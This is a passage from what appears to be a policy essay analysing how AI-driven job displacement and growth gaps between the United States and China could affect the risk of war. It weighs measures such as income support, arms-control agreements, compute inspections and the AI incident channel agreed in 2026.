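AI could make crises harder to manage by giving leaders less time to decide and filling the news with convincing fakes. An autonomous weapon might also hit a great power's forces by mistake. But AI could also improve early warning. And supporting one side in someone else's war can let a state avoid fighting a rival directly. Russia used local proxies this way in eastern Ukraine from 2014, before its full invasion in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more small wars would probably make great-power war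 more likely, but they are much less sure how large the effect would be.

Small wars can also worsen relations between great powers that stay out of the fighting. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have tested AI in combat, and one Ukrainian system identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Other governments feel pressure to match the systems that work. Arms races between established rivals have tended to coincide with a markedly higher risk of war, which is worrying for the United States and China. However, cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on large armoured attacks in Ukraine, which might discourage other countries from attacking.

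### When several effects occur together

Levy's suggestion that a leader may be especially willing to fight when facing both unrest at home and decline abroad implies that we can't always add the effects up separately. Suppose severe unemployment raises the risk of war by 50%, an extreme growth gap triples it, and both together multiply it by 4.5. With the same chances as before, 30% and 10%, the total added to the baseline depends on how often they coincide:

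- 35% if they never happen together
- 38% if they are independent
- 45% if the growth gap always comes with severe unemployment

Powerful AI could both displace office workers and cause a country's relative decline, so the two are more likely to coincide than if they were independent. But they may not affect the same country. The country that leads in AI could have the most displaced office workers, while its rival is in relative decline.

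Unrest in the leading country could still be dangerous, because it could stop the government from making concessions. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state offered all of today's benefits attacked only over a loss of more than 14 percentage points. If angry voters kept the rising state from offering more than half of those benefits, a loss of more than four points would be enough. Job loss could therefore help cause a war even if the government facing the unrest neither wanted one nor attacked.

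A growth gap and bad judgement could also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about who is stronger. If machines reduced each side's cost of war from 10% of the prize to 4%, the combined overconfidence needed to rule out a settlement would fall from 20 percentage points to 8.

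Relative decline might also make accidental nuclear war more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing their leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind. Automation might deter deliberate attacks on a state but make that state more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

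Other combinations would reduce the danger. If Chiozza and Goemans are right that insecure leaders start fewer crises, unemployment could make a declining state more cautious. Suppose unemployment lowered the risk of war by 10% instead of raising it, including when a growth gap had tripled that risk. If the growth gap always came with unemployment, the two together would raise the baseline risk by 15%, compared with 20% for the growth gap alone.

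Displaced workers could also demand limits on AI, which would slow the leading country's growth and give its rival less to fear. But if the rival did not slow down too, it might take the lead, and the former leader would then have to decide how to respond to its decline.

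## When AI governance would have to act

Many of the measures that might reduce these dangers take years to prepare, so governments would have to start before they knew whether they needed them. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders have a poor record of preparing early. These leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. Governments also can't easily know how long they have to prepare. Experts in a panel discussion summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) gave widely varying dates for AGI, but several saw shortening forecasts as a reason to plan early.

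### Income support before the jobs disappear

Governments usually take years to build a new benefit system. The US Congress created unemployment insurance in August 1935, but most states paid nothing until 1938, nine years after the stock market crash. In 2010 the British government announced Universal Credit, which merged six older benefits. It planned to move everyone to the new system by 2017 and was still doing so in 2025. Adding money to an existing system is much faster. In 2020 Congress got extra money to unemployed Americans within weeks. But many states' computers were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former wage, so every recipient got the same additional $600 a week.

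American unemployment insurance would give many of the people displaced by AI only brief help, and others none. Benefits usually last up to 26 weeks and go to people who have lost a job. So far AI seems to have hurt mainly young people whom employers never hired, and someone who has never worked usually can't claim benefits. Covering them would require new rules and new taxes. In the rapid displacement scenario, 10 to 27 million more Americans would be unemployed. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $300 billion to $810 billion, or roughly 1% to 2.5% of American output.

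In the Depression, several years of hardship raised the fascist vote, while a single bad year had no reliable effect. If voters reacted to AI the same way, a government would have perhaps three years to act after job losses began. A programme that took five years to build would have to start two years before the losses did. Congress could avoid guessing the date by passing a law now that starts payments automatically once joblessness reaches a set level. That would cost little if displacement stayed slow. But the trigger would have to include people who never found a first job and stopped looking, because the ordinary unemployment rate leaves them out.

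The main reason to build such a programme is the hardship itself. Preventing war is a fairly weak reason, because the evidence that hardship leads to war is weak.

### Agreements before one side is ahead

Rivals should find it easier to agree on limits while neither expects to win. Suppose two states are racing to build AGI, and its benefits are worth 100 in total. Accidents and sabotage during the race would destroy 10, leaving 80 for the winner and 10 for the loser. An agreement would avoid that loss and give each state 50. A state that thinks it has a chance q of winning expects 10 + 70q from the race, so it prefers the agreement if q is below about 57%. Two evenly matched states would therefore both sign, but a state with a 70% chance of winning would expect 59 from the race and refuse.

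The stronger state might still accept better terms, such as 60 for itself and 40 for its rival. Both would then do better than by racing, from which the rival expects only 31. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was similarly unequal, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan later demanded equality and left the treaty system at the end of 1936. An unequal agreement may last only as long as the weaker side tolerates it.

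Uncertainty about who is ahead helps only if it makes both sides modest about their chances. If each state in the example thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55.5 from the race. Those expectations add up to 111, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

A shared danger makes agreement easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explore how risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. If racing destroyed 30 of the 100 at stake in the example, leaving the winner with 70 and the loser with nothing, even the two overconfident states would expect only 45.5 each from racing and would prefer to sign, provided they believed in the danger.

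The history of nuclear arms control roughly fits this pattern. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. By then they could also count each other's missile silos by satellite, so equality may not have been the main reason for the agreement.

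If one side later pulls ahead, it will have a reason to leave the agreement. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries monitor arms control and make binding commitments. If so, agreements could become easier to keep after AGI arrives, but governments would have to get through the most dangerous years without that help.

### Whether faster or slower development is safer

The RAND collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues contains two opposing views on the speed of AI development. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is the wait before AGI, when governments know that a powerful technology is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises. A fast and fairly open race would shorten this period.

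Kreps also expects AGI to prevent misunderstandings once it arrives. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect both economies. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. But a government that distrusts a rival's diplomats has little reason to trust the rival's simulations. Kreps accepts that if both sides used the same systems, they could make the same mistakes. AGI also might not end the uncertainty, because governments would still not know how soon their rivals would reach superintelligence.

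Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that racing is itself dangerous because it tempts companies and countries to neglect safety. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. In 2025 companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas in 2023 they sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that better testing procedures explain part of this change.

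This evidence comes from commercial products, so its connection to war is indirect. Brundage describes the danger of a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene. He takes the name from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. He also describes the danger of an attack on a rival whose AI threatens to open "a massive gap in economic growth rates". The Cold War superpowers had years to work out how to deter each other and communicate in a crisis, but AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

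Who is right depends partly on how much racing raises the yearly risk of war. If AGI takes 20 years to arrive and the risk of war is 1% a year, the total risk is about 18%. If racing cuts the wait to five years but raises the yearly risk to 3%, the total falls to about 14%. At 4% a year, the total is again just over 18%. Cutting the wait to a quarter therefore lowers the total risk only if it makes each year less than about four times as dangerous.

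The two also compare different things. Kreps prefers a fast, open race to a slow, secretive one, while Brundage expects fast races to make everyone careless. Neither defends a race that is both fast and secretive, which may be the most likely kind. Kreps notes that a government might refuse to be open if it hoped to gain an advantage from secrecy. She assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since 2025 has been closer to his timetable. This shortens the long wait that Kreps fears, but it also leaves less time to establish the openness that her argument needs.

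#### Speed and displaced workers

Slower development helps displaced workers. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million jobs and the economy can find new work for 1 million people a year. If the losses are spread over ten years, nobody has to wait long for a job. If they happen over five years, 5 million people are still out of work at the end. Slower development also gives governments time to build support programmes.

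#### Speed and growth gaps

How a slowdown affects a growth gap depends on which country slows down. Suppose, as before, that the leading country's growth jumps from 3% to 30% twelve months before its rival's. If only the leader slows down, the gap narrows and then reopens in the rival's favour.

| Delay by the leader | Country whose growth jumps first | Size of its economy relative to the other |
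|---|---|---|
| None | Leader, by 12 months | 1.26 |
| 6 months | Leader, by 6 months | 1.12 |
| 12 months | Neither | 1.00 |
| 18 months | Rival, by 6 months | 1.12 |
| 24 months | Rival, by 12 months | 1.26 |

A short delay by the leading country could therefore make preventive war less likely, contrary to the common view that slowing down unilaterally is always dangerous. But governments don't know exactly how far ahead they are, so a country with a lead of only a few months could easily lose it by mistake, and might then fear its rival's growth.

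If both countries slow down, how they do it affects how long the leader stays ahead. If each halves its speed of development, the follower takes twice as long to close the same technical gap, so a lead of six months becomes a lead of a year. A ceiling on AI capabilities would instead let the follower catch up while the leader waited, so the leader is less likely to accept it.

### Riding out a rival's lead

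A government can prepare for a rival's lead without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller call their version of this strategy "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. It would aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many choices open as possible.

In the earlier example of preventive war, a declining state attacked if its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 14 percentage points. If a rival's AI would reduce that chance by 20 points, but new defences would limit the loss to 10, the state would no longer have a reason to attack. It could start preparing these defences immediately, because it doesn't need its rival's consent. It should start early, since military equipment often takes years to design and build.

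The strategy is most reassuring when the weaker side uses it, because a leader that also becomes more resilient may pull further ahead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. For example, if accidents and attacks cut one country's annual growth by two percentage points more than another's, the more resilient country's economy would be about a fifth larger after ten years. Defences can also alarm a rival if they look useful for an attack, as missile defences do. Riding out a rival's lead also doesn't help displaced workers, though a more resilient economy might lose fewer jobs to accidents.

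### A cartel of states and companies

Traditional arms control works best on weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian goods. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model may both write advertisements and plan air strikes. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because checking how a country uses it would require access to both military and commercial secrets.

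One proposal is to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, help pay for compliance, or shut non-members out of valuable markets.

Such standards could reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of a spy agency watching AI projects, fewer than one alarm in six was correct. If clear markings cut the share of harmless projects that looked suspicious from 10% to 2%, almost half of the alarms would be correct. The cartel would probably have to start while a few companies still dominate AI, and before armed forces build too many systems on civilian models and chips.

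A government could cheat by using a civilian system for military work, and in a war it would have a strong reason to. Excluded countries might also see the cartel as a way to keep them poor, especially if members raised prices or restricted access. The proposal does little about growth gaps between members, since civilian AI would produce most of the growth. The cartel isn't meant to protect workers from displacement, though it might save some jobs for a while if it slowed adoption.

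### Sharing the gains

A country that gained far more from AI than others could share some of the benefits, but cash alone would not close a large growth gap between great powers. If one country's economy became twice as large as its rival's, giving the rival a fifth of the difference would take a tenth of the richer country's output and still leave it 1.5 times as rich as its rival. Most rich countries spend less than half of one percent of their national income on foreign aid.

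Sharing the technology would do more, because the other country's growth could take off sooner. In the earlier calculation, cutting its delay from two years to six months would leave the leader's economy 1.12 times as large as the other country's, instead of 1.6 times. But the recipient might also use the technology for its armed forces, or come to depend on a supply that it expected to lose.

In 1952 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none could secretly prepare for war. The arrangement lasted fifty years, but its members also relied on American protection, and the United States and China have no common protector.

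Sharing with poorer countries would be cheaper and might help with displacement there. Payments to India, for example, could replace some of the wages and tax revenue it loses to AI. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies should find this promise easiest to make while such profits still seem unlikely. Once a company is making them, it has more to lose by signing, and its government may want the money for displaced workers at home.

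### Verified limits on development

Countries could also agree to limit the computing power that anyone uses to develop AI. Brundage thinks inspectors could check compliance because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. He would model the system on the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities.

Counting chips would leave several gaps. One country may secretly control a data centre in another. Inspectors may know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. The limit on chips would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years developers could do with about 11 chips what once took 100.

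Faster AI progress would also make inspections less effective. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month. If the project needs 18 months to produce a dangerous lead, they have an 85% chance of finding it in time. If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 27%. Undetected cheating could create the lead that the limits were supposed to prevent. The Soviet Union secretly built a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

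Researchers would have to develop the inspection methods before governments could rely on them. Brundage believes this would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI. Inspection may get harder with time, because China is building its own chip industry, which would give inspectors two supply chains to follow. Until the methods are ready, governments could arrange joint safety research, visits to each other's laboratories and advance notice of major new models. Limits strict enough to slow automation would also help displaced workers, but limits on only the most powerful systems might leave companies free to replace people with existing systems.

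### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

Governments had adopted little of this by late 2026, and most new AI law dealt with other problems.

| Measure | What it covers | Displacement | Growth gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No | No |
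| The European Union's rules for high-risk AI, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Safeguards for AI in areas such as hiring and policing | Only how employers use AI to judge workers | No |
| Talks between the United States and China | AI risks and warnings about incidents | No | Not directly |

The California law defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries or property damage, so no number of job losses would count. The two state laws might still help a little to avoid war, because the safety plans give foreign governments some of the openness that Kreps thinks a race needs. But the laws apply to companies, and the plans reveal little about what armed forces do with AI. The European rules exempt military uses altogether.

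The European rules also show how slowly governments can act. The European Commission proposed them in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years later. In the most extreme growth scenario, one country's economy could become twice the size of its rival's in less than half that time.

Diplomacy has moved faster, though it began badly. At the first US-China talks on AI, in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in May 2026, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). At a September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree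 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes these steps as useful but not a major breakthrough.

The superpowers created their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so a U.S.-China channel for AI incidents before any comparable crisis would be an improvement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that talks between the two countries would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that agencies with overlapping responsibilities may be a more immediate obstacle than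 mistrust.

On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries kept to this, it would reduce the danger of a flash war, but a government could still deliberately attack a rival whose growth it feared.

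Neither Trump nor Xi seems ready to accept limits on AI development. Both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). At an Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*.

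American chip controls probably affect the growth gap with China more than any of these measures, because they influence how quickly China can catch up. Yet the United States kept them out of the September proposal for an incident channel (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and they remained in dispute after the leaders met again in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Carnegie Endowment opposes trading chips for Chinese safety commitments. Such a trade would narrow the gap, but the United States could not take back the chips if China later broke its commitments.
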